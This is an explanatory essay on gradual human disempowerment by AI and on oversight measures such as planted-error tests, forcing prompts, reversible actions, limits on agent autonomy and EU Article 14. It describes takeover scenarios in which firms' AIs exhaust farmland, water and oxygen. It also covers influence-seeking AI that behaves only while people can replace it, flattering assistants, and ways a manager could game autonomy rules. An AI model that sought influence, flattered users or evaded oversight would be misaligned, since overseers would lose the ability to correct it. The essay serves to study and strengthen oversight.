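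People live well at this stage because the firms sell them abundant goods at very low prices. But human-run banks are too slow for the firms, so they switch to purely digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Even the firms' own board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Legal cases against the firms are very hard to bring because antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are benefiting from the low prices.

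Eventually everyone agrees that the companies are working against humanity's long-term survival. By then the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs, so the companies no longer have to appease anyone. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until people can no longer survive.

In one of Critch's variants, firms automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries attract companies with looser rules and grow rich, and stricter countries relax their rules or become less important. Governments could shut down the production web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everybody who depends on them.

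Each story ends the same way because the competitive pressure stays the same, whoever takes each step. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives if one person wanders off or another takes the lead. If he is right, making one company's AI safe would do little to change the outcome, because another company can take its place. He therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as make individual systems safe.

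The weakest step in this scenario is the one from cheap goods to a lack of oxygen. Shareholders need oxygen too, so if each firm's AI served them well, they would tell it to stop. The scenario therefore requires either AI objectives that have drifted away from what the owners want, or owners who all see the danger but would lose out by slowing down first. A board might tell its automated chief executive to stop consulting it because the meetings lose the firm business, even though every board would prefer that they all met. Fishing fleets that share a stock face a similar problem, and while some have agreed on quotas in time, others have fished until the stock collapsed.

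### Selection without a plan

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection works on any systems that compete and vary, and that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards others. He concludes that the most successful AI agents are likely to have undesirable traits, which could cause humanity to lose control of its future.

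*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses "selfish" for any trait that expands AIs' influence at people's expense, whether or not the AI intends this. An AI that helps people build a smarter but less understandable successor has behaved selfishly in this sense, even if it was only following instructions.

Selection can change an economy without anybody changing their mind. Suppose one working agent in 100 runs almost unsupervised, and the firms that use such agents grow 10 per cent faster each year than the rest. After *n* years, the ratio of unsupervised to supervised agents is

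ratio = (1 ÷ 99) × 1.1ⁿ

Unsupervised agents become the majority after about 48 years. With a 50 per cent advantage, it takes just over 11.

The size of the advantage therefore matters a lot, and it could be negative. People bred dogs from wolves by keeping the animals that suited them. Firms also select when they keep obedient agents and discard troublesome ones, as do regulators when they ban a dangerous product. Hendrycks's conclusion follows only if freedom from oversight gives agents an advantage, and if the people who choose between agents can't see its drawbacks or aren't affected by them.

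### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies and governments serve people. One is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other, which they think may matter more, is that these institutions can't function without people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. People have never seen a society without this dependence, so they easily overlook it.

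If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and staffs the police, a government has less reason to keep its citizens educated or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to those of states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. When a state doesn't need its people's labour, accountable institutions may be harder to build than to keep.

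Culture could drift in a similar way. Ideas that destroyed the communities holding them have tended to die out, because only living people could spread them. AI systems could keep spreading such ideas.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why one institution might not make up for another's failure. If people lose their wages to AI, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on a state that no longer relies on their taxes, and the companies could use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion.

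Some of this could begin before AI can do the work. Firms and individuals have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect AI to replace it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes replacement more likely. The share of Anthropic's technical hires who are junior has fallen, which is consistent with this, although one fast-growing company is weak evidence about an economy.

People could end up disempowered in relative or absolute terms. In the relative case, they stay comfortable while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In the absolute case, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

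### Which versions need an AI with harmful goals?

| Version | What drives the loss | Does an AI need harmful goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting what people can measure | Measures that capture only part of what people want | No |
| Greedy patterns | Training that happens to favour systems that seek influence | Yes, though nobody intends them |
| Production web | Pressure on firms to produce more, faster | Not at first, but the firms' objectives end up in conflict with human survival |
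| Selection | Firms copying whichever systems compete best | No, selfish effects are enough |
| Institutions that don't need people | Loss of people's value as workers, taxpayers and soldiers | No |

*Universal Paperclips* belongs with the greedy patterns, since its AI has a harmful goal from the start of the game. Getting AI's goals right could prevent that kind of catastrophe, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would not be enough to prevent every kind, because civilisation can drift away from human interests even while each AI does what its own user asked.

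*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed critique, argues that the drift probably wouldn't go so far. Even if human labour becomes worthless, people will still own the companies and machines, so the income will go to them. If AIs somehow earned wages of their own, governments could tax those wages at more than half. This suggests that a few people would become enormously powerful, but humans would still be in charge. The critique's rough guess is that all humans losing power even though AI is aligned is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

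Others are far more worried. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. Neither figure comes from data. The critique is persuasive about ownership, but someone whose wages are gone and whose vote no longer matters may care little whether an AI or a few dozen strangers make the remaining decisions. The difference matters more for the chance of recovery, because the strangers could still change course.

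### Why there may be no alarm

A gradual loss of control could be harder to notice than a sudden disaster such as a plane crash. It might coincide with economic growth, cheap goods and better public services, and few people look for problems when things seem to be going well. Even in the production web, worried board members cannot point to any harm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decrease too subtly for anyone to detect before people have ceded their authority.

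AI systems that check one another may not provide a warning either. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* explains that when agents share a blind spot, it looks to the people watching as if several agents have checked the work and agreed. If the wholesaler, its supplier and its bank all use the same model, a misleading invoice could pass through all three unchallenged.

The same silence could leave a society vulnerable to sudden failure. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh compares the process to a boiling frog, with smaller AI harms slowly weakening a society until some event makes it collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes gradual loss of control as a decline in resilience that ends in a critical event.

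Suppose a city's shops and warehouses hold ten days' food, and clerks could restart deliveries by hand in four days. A fault that stops every AI agent that orders food would cause a difficult week. Years later, the agents predict demand so well that the shops and warehouses hold only three days' food, and nobody remembers how to plan the routes, so a restart would take three weeks. After the same fault, the city would run out of food in three days and get no deliveries for another 18.

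In this example, the agents have no harmful goals, and each change saves money. Systems that sought influence would make the situation worse, since an AI that had behaved well only because people could replace it would lose that reason once they couldn't.

### Slow adoption and new kinds of control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people have to adapt each use of it to the real world. A program can master chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them learn from crashes.

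They also expect people to move into control work, as factory workers once moved from handling materials to monitoring machines. They agree that a person who must approve every action either starts approving without checking or loses out to a less safe competitor. But they consider this an extreme form of oversight, and trust instead in audits, monitoring, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. They think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business.

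Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) apply the idea to programming in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. They describe much knowledge work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering, in which AI compresses only the middle layer. They argue that deciding and delivering will resist automation even as AI becomes more capable. Narayanan said in a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example if AI begins to improve itself recursively.

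The accounts of Kulveit and colleagues and Christiano's slow version already describe gradual change, so slow adoption does not answer them as well as it answers predictions of sudden collapse. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a technology can arrive gradually and still differ in kind from earlier ones. On control work, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* argues more specifically that people moved to mental work when machines replaced muscle, and that it is unclear where they would go if machines replaced mental work as well.

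Anthropic's experience supports both sides. Its employees have moved into control work, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, but its engineers still can't read most of what their agents write, so control work can grow quickly and still fall behind. The 2025 essay also noted that nobody had yet seen rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, and named the rate of adoption as the thing to watch. Coding agents have since become an example of such adoption, at least in software.

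### Regulators, markets and rival states

Many races to cut corners on safety have eventually stopped. Narayanan and Kapoor list the American garment, meatpacking, steamboat and mining industries, where companies could pass the cost of accidents on to others until regulation made them bear it. More recently, Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Cruise, another self-driving car company, lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which was more cautious and had the best safety results.

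This record challenges the second link of the chain, because the careless firms in these industries didn't win. But Narayanan and Kapoor offer a counterexample themselves. Social media companies competed to make their feeds rely more on recommendations, and neither markets nor regulators did much about it. They attribute the difference to how easily people can trace the harm. A crash has a time, a place and a manufacturer, whereas researchers still argue about what feeds do to their users. A gradual loss of influence looks much more like the harm from feeds.

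Countries compete too, and no regulator has authority over them all. Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason for countries to race, since one that deploys unsafe AI mostly harms itself. They compare civilian AI to nuclear power, which many countries restricted after a public backlash. Their analysis leaves out military AI. Kulveit and colleagues include it, and expect states that rely on people for defence to fall behind those that give more power to AI.

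President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, according to *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha 2026). The speech shows that at least one leader thinks of AI as a race, but it doesn't show that any government has weakened its oversight for that reason. Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned that talk of racing was mostly about inventing AI, not about deploying it hastily.

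### Would well-aligned AI warn people?

If AI is truthful and capable, leaders can ask it where their decisions are heading. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, and that they would want honest advice and could coordinate once they saw they were about to lose power. Because the danger develops slowly, people would also understand it better later and could then use AI to deal with it.

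In a comment on Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a halfway state would be unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as social media feeds that manipulate users for clicks. If they had already lost the power to undo such harms, they would go on to lose nearly all control. On this view, a long, comfortable decline is unlikely because people would soon either fix the problems or lose control.

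A warning helps only if people act on it. Governments have had clear scientific advice about climate change for decades and still do less than it calls for. Loyal AI advisers might not protect ordinary people either. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* points out that companies and states can coordinate better than individuals. Even if everyone had a capable AI working for them, they could still lose power to organisations with the same tools. The post concludes that people would also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens.

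People might also prefer not to hear the warning. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to make the best case for the view it criticises, and its author found the result more convincing than expected. It imagines a world with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs. Customers choose assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, so companies sell more of those. Honest assistants are still available, but most people dismiss their warnings as attacks from a rival group. The first step is believable, since Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users preferred models that flattered them, but the later steps are speculation.

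### Resistance along the way

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues leave out how people react. Both describe feedback that makes things worse, such as companies using their wealth to buy political influence, but none that slows the process down. Yet people form movements, go on strike, elect different governments and refuse to use things they dislike. A society that slides into catastrophe without serious opposition would be unusual.

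This is a strong objection to any prediction of a steady progression from today to disaster. The banks that tightened their controls are a small example of the feedback Jedlička has in mind. But he suspects that the worst disruption may come from conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems exist.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that people's resistance will weaken over time. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a protest works partly because the police might refuse to break it up. Both lose their force if AI does those jobs. If this is right, people will find it easiest to resist in the early years, when they have the least evidence that they need to.

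## What keeps a handover reversible?

A handover is reversible if people can take the work back and bear the expense and disruption of doing so. The bracket maker lost that ability in a good year, because her gauges, her last press setter and the slack in her delivery times all looked like waste. Keeping a way back means paying for such things before anyone can prove they are needed. The people who review the machine's work have to stay attentive, and those who might have to do the work have to stay skilled. People also have to keep the power to intervene and a sound way of deciding when to give the machine more freedom.

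Mitchell and colleagues have compiled an inventory of measures for AI agents, most of which protect attention.

| Kind of measure | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Friction before a decision | Recording one's own view first; choosing whether and when to see the AI's answer; questions about assumptions; explicit verification before consequential actions |
| Choosing what people decide | Limits on what the agent may do without approval; review of related actions in one batch; automated pre-checks; interfaces that direct attention |
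| Monitoring | Planted errors; audits of past decisions; tracking review times and refusals; tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise (new); tracking whether the agent's style changes as users tire (new) |
| Training | Regular work without AI; practice in reading AI output sceptically; learning to notice one's own fatigue |
| Workload | Enforced breaks; rotation between tasks; shifts |
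| Roles | Reviewers who know the work, do not benefit from approving it, and earn rewards for careful review |

The two items marked "new" are Mitchell and colleagues' own proposals, which they have not tested. The rest draw on earlier research, much of it about tools simpler than agents, and the paper doesn't test the set as a whole. Breaks, rotation, separate roles, planted errors and audits have the advantage of not relying on a tired reviewer to notice that she is tired.

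### Fewer approvals, and rested people to give them

A company can protect reviewers' attention by asking them for fewer approvals. It can let the agent act freely within set limits and require approval only for decisions that need human judgement. It can also group related actions so that a reviewer sees all the changes in a finished piece of work together.

If each of the wholesaler's orders takes 20 actions, its 10,000 actions a day make up 500 orders. At a minute per order, one person could review them all in a little over eight hours, whereas reviewing each action separately at the same pace would take 21 people. But an order takes longer to judge than a single action, and at ten minutes per order the firm would need about ten reviewers. The agent also prepares the whole order before the reviewer sees it, so the firm has to keep everything in draft until the reviewer approves it.

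Claude Code users seem to engage more with plans than with single commands, but that doesn't show how many additional dangerous actions they would catch by reviewing plans.

Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, so limiting session length is a reasonable precaution, though the experiment didn't test whether a rest would have helped. The drawback of rotating reviewers is that the next one doesn't know what has been happening. The operators Bainbridge described came in early to get a feel for the process. If reviewers on four-hour shifts overlap by half an hour for the same reason, the firm pays for an eighth more reviewing.

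### Planting errors to test the reviewer

A firm can find out whether its reviewers are still paying attention by planting known errors in the agent's work and counting how many they catch. When somebody misses too many, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a different task or retraining. The count also helps the firm estimate how many real errors there were:

real errors = real errors found ÷ share of planted errors caught

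If a reviewer finds 12 real errors in a month and catches 60 per cent of planted errors, there were probably about 20 real errors, and eight got through. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects in a coding agent's work and watched 36 people use the agent for short programming tasks. Some of the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. In the first round, participants found and fixed 10 of 36 such defects. The researchers then showed participants their results, and in the second round participants fixed 18 of 35. The feedback may have caused the improvement, but everyone received it, so practice could also explain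 the change.

When participants missed a defect and rated their confidence, they chose 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases. A manager who asks reviewers whether they are sure will therefore learn very little. The study also included visible failures, where the checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem. Straight after one of these, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects. When a single correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, but if the pattern holds, a planted error may make a reviewer more alert only briefly.

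Tests with planted errors can also overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak cautions that we don't know how this mix of errors compares with the mix in real papers. A firm that plants only wrong prices would not learn whether its reviewers notice a missing delivery address.

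The tests need to be fairly large. A reviewer who catches 15 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 50 to 90 per cent, so a firm that plants 20 a month could take a long time to notice a decline. The firm also has to remove every planted error that gets through. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge staff, and that people may learn to score well without reviewing any better.

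### Making people think before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing functions are prompts or delays that interrupt the habit of accepting whatever a machine suggests. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three. In one, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, and could then change their minds. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button.

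The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but with fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient three-quarters of the time. The table compares the forcing designs with ordinary ones that showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
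|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but people without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Forcing made almost no difference to overall scores. Since participants gained 19 percentage points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, they probably did slightly worse on the rest. Forcing is therefore most useful when following a bad suggestion does more harm than rejecting a good one, as when the AI suggests deleting a database. The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to a view first is better than having to wait.

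Buçinca and colleagues also found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. Participants who did well when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system less. On average, participants rated how much they liked the forcing designs at 3.62 out of 5 and the ordinary ones at 3.78, a small difference that could be due to chance, but they found the forcing designs more complex. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more from the forcing designs. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 per cent. For everyone else the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could have been chance.

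Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending users against manipulative AI conversations, cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks, which is closer to supervising an agent. Asking them what the plan assumed reduced overreliance the most, without adding to their mental load. Asking what would happen if a step changed worked less well, and combining the two questions was no better and possibly worse. Yet users found the question about changing a step more helpful, so a company that chooses prompts by user ratings could easily drop the more effective one.

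### Practising without the machine

A reviewer who pays close attention can still miss an error that she doesn't know enough to recognise. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, Python beginners caught 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and they rated their own skill. Still, the result suggests that people learn to check code much better by programming than by running agents.

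Aviation regulators advise pilots to keep flying by hand. The World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox similarly recommends that employers require office workers to practise regularly without AI, rather than rely on each worker's good intentions. An engineer who works unaided for half a day a month gives up about 2.5 per cent of her time with the agents. In a firm with 40 engineers, that adds up to the working time of one full-time engineer.

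What an engineer practises also matters. The pilots in Casner's study had kept their handling skills better than the thinking that goes with them. An engineer might get more from tracing the cause of an old failure without help than from typing out routine code. But the case for unaided practice rests mostly on an analogy with flying, and the evidence is limited even there.

Juniors need the practice more, because they have no old skill to fall back on. A firm could have a junior engineer write her own solution before she opens the agent's, then explain the differences to a senior colleague. This trains her, makes her think the problem through before she sees an answer, and will occasionally reveal a mistake by the agent. But it is slow, and the firm pays for work an agent could have done in minutes. If she leaves after three years, a competitor gets most of the benefit, which gives each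 firm a reason to let others do the training.

### Being able to stop, and to carry on

Overseers also need an effective way to respond when they find a problem. The easiest protection is to make permanent actions reversible for a while. A company can keep deleted files for 30 days in a store that the agent cannot empty, and hold outgoing payments for an hour. A person's approval is best kept for actions that cannot be undone, such as sending a confidential file to a customer, where it is worth the delay. Holds also slow legitimate work, so a firm that has promised instant service will be tempted to shorten them.

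Stopping an agent can do damage. Suppose the wholesaler stops the agent halfway through the day's orders. Some suppliers have confirmed, others have received half an order, and the agent has paid for goods it hasn't yet told the warehouse to expect. If clerks start again from the top of the list, they will order some of the steel twice. A safe stop would let the agent finish or cancel each open order and leave a list of what it had done. The firm can only find out whether this works by trying it, preferably on a quiet day.

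The firm also has to keep trading while the agent is off. If a clerk can handle 50 orders a day by hand, the firm would need ten clerks for its usual 500. Three trained clerks can handle 150, which may be enough if the firm has already decided which customers come first. The three can do other work most of the time, provided they practise handling orders by hand. A firm that holds a practice drill every quarter will also notice if it no longer has three trained clerks.

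More power to intervene isn't always safer. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how the US Navy tells F/A-18 fighter pilots to keep their hands off the stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers, because the flight computer sets the best angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot watches closely but stays what the flight manual calls "out of the loop". Some decisions happen too fast for a person to improve them. People then have to exercise control earlier, by deciding when to use the system and testing it thoroughly, or later, by limiting the damage a failure can do.

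### A rule for extending an agent's freedom

Firms tend to give an agent more freedom when things have gone well and somebody wants to go faster. A rule written beforehand for when to grant that freedom makes it harder to adjust the standard to fit whatever has just happened. NASA adjusted its standard in this way after seeing damage to the space shuttle's O-rings.

Suppose the wholesaler starts again with an agent whose every action a person reviews. It then uses this formula to set how many actions a month the agent may take without review:

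unreviewed actions = *B* × *c* × *n* ÷ 3

Here *B* is the number of harmful actions a month that the firm can absorb, *c* is the share of planted errors that its reviewers catch, and *n* is the number of actions they have reviewed without finding a harmful one. The formula follows from the fact that, even after a clean record, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ (*c* × *n*) when reviewers are imperfect. That rate times the number of unreviewed actions a month must not exceed *B*.

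Say the firm can absorb five harmful actions a month, its reviewers catch 80 per cent of planted errors, and they review 3,000 actions a month. After one clean month, the agent may take 5 × 0.8 × 3,000 ÷ 3 = 4,000 unreviewed actions a month. After six clean months, it may take 24,000 a month. At that pace, the agent would need 75 months to reach 300,000 a month, the volume the wholesaler jumped to in one step. But if the firm first caps the size of each order, so that a harmful one costs $1,000 instead of $10,000, the firm can absorb 50 a month and the agent can reach 300,000 a month in seven and a half months.

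The rule also needs a way to reduce the number of unreviewed actions. Reviewers keep checking 3,000 actions a month, chosen at random from all the agent's work. If they find one harmful action, the firm divides by 4.7 instead of 3, the equivalent figure for a record with one failure. If they find two within three months, the agent automatically drops back to 4,000 unreviewed actions and *n* returns to zero. The firm also resets *n* whenever the developer replaces the model.

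| True rate of harmful actions | Chance of an automatic return in any three months |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 42% |
| 1 in 1,000 | More than 99% |

The rule would therefore rarely penalize a very good agent, and would almost always be triggered if an agent became much worse. A moderate decline has a roughly even chance of triggering it. Reviewing more actions would help, but would take more work.

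An automatic return also requires people to take the work back. If the agent falls from 24,000 unreviewed actions a month to 4,000, somebody has to review the other 20,000. At a minute each, that takes two full-time employees. Without them, the firm has to slow down, and it will be under pressure to suspend the rule just when it applies.

A manager who wanted a higher limit could game this rule without breaking it. She could give the agent easy repeat orders while the count builds up and save the difficult suppliers for later. She could plant obvious errors. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of those but only 20 per cent of real ones, the formula allows four times as many unreviewed actions as it should. She could decide that an order for the wrong steel was not harmful because the supplier took it back. Or she could leave the second failure of the quarter in her inbox until the next quarter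 begins.

Most of these tricks work only if the same person runs the agent and judges its results. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the work is approved, and the case for separation is even stronger for whoever sets the limits. Someone outside sales could draw the sample, plant the errors and decide what counts as harm, using a definition written before the first order. That person will know less about the orders than the sales manager and will need the authority to refuse, which NASA's safety office lacked after *Challenger*.

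Small steps can also stay below a rule's threshold. If any increase of 10 per cent or more needs outside approval, a manager can ask for 9 per cent eight times and nearly double the volume. A yearly review should therefore compare the present arrangement with the one the firm started from, and cover more than volume. Such a review would have listed all five of the bracket maker's changes together, from the automatic steel orders to the overnight deliveries. She could then have asked what it would take to stop the line for a week, a question that none of the five decisions had required her to ask.

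### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty. Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants, but probably not the wholesaler's ordering agent. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state. The measures must match the system's risks and level of autonomy, so more autonomous systems should have stronger oversight.

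When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers who consider this rule disproportionate can waive it for police, border and asylum authorities.

None of this applies yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that a law postponing them took effect six days earlier. Article 14 will now apply in the European Union from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in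 any case. Whether an AI agent already on the market has to comply may depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change of design.

Article 14 of the AI Act is strongest on overseers' power to intervene. To keep them attentive, it requires providers to help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Even when a provider includes a warning, the employer decides whether a reviewer has forty seconds or ten minutes for each file.

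The law does less to preserve people's skills. The 2026 amendments require companies to support their staff's AI literacy but state that companies need not guarantee any particular level of it. A company could therefore let its last expert retire and still comply.

### When a human reviewer makes a bad system look safe

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that such policies can do harm. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Some restrict only decisions made solely by a machine, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having a person sign off. Others require officials to keep their discretion or to exercise "meaningful" oversight.

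All of them assume that people can oversee AI effectively, but Green finds that most of the evidence suggests they can't. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges do overrule risk scores, but often to detain defendants whose scores favored release. Explanations can make people trust bad advice more, and automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify. How often people overrule a machine is therefore a poor measure of how well they oversee it.

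Green argues that a requirement people cannot fulfil may be worse than none, because it makes a faulty system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the score is useful only if it can change sentences, and then it has to be good enough to do so. The court relied on the judge's discretion instead of settling whether the score was good enough.

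The reviewer also takes the blame for the system's errors. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief faulted the investigation and said the technology had not failed. Yet he and the vendors had chosen to use a system that, by his own account, was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Green's criticism of human oversight covers only a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, as when a reviewer approves a single action. It doesn't count against drills, backups or limits set in advance. Even for single decisions, the evidence is mixed. Green cites a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff managed to override many of an algorithm's errors, and accepts that forcing functions can help.

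Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to show by experiment that the people assigned to oversee the algorithm can do so. The agency would test the arrangement first with lay people, then with the officials who would use it, and keep monitoring it afterwards. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could start. Green doesn't want to remove people from decisions in general, but would let an algorithm decide mostly by itself where the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, because too much human involvement could make the results worse.

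This would be slow, and the agency running the tests would be one that wants the algorithm. Private firms have no equivalent of public approval, but they can also test first, by planting errors in the agent's work before they start to rely on the reviewer. If she catches only one in twenty, the firm knows that it can't rely on her approval and has to limit the damage the agent can do.
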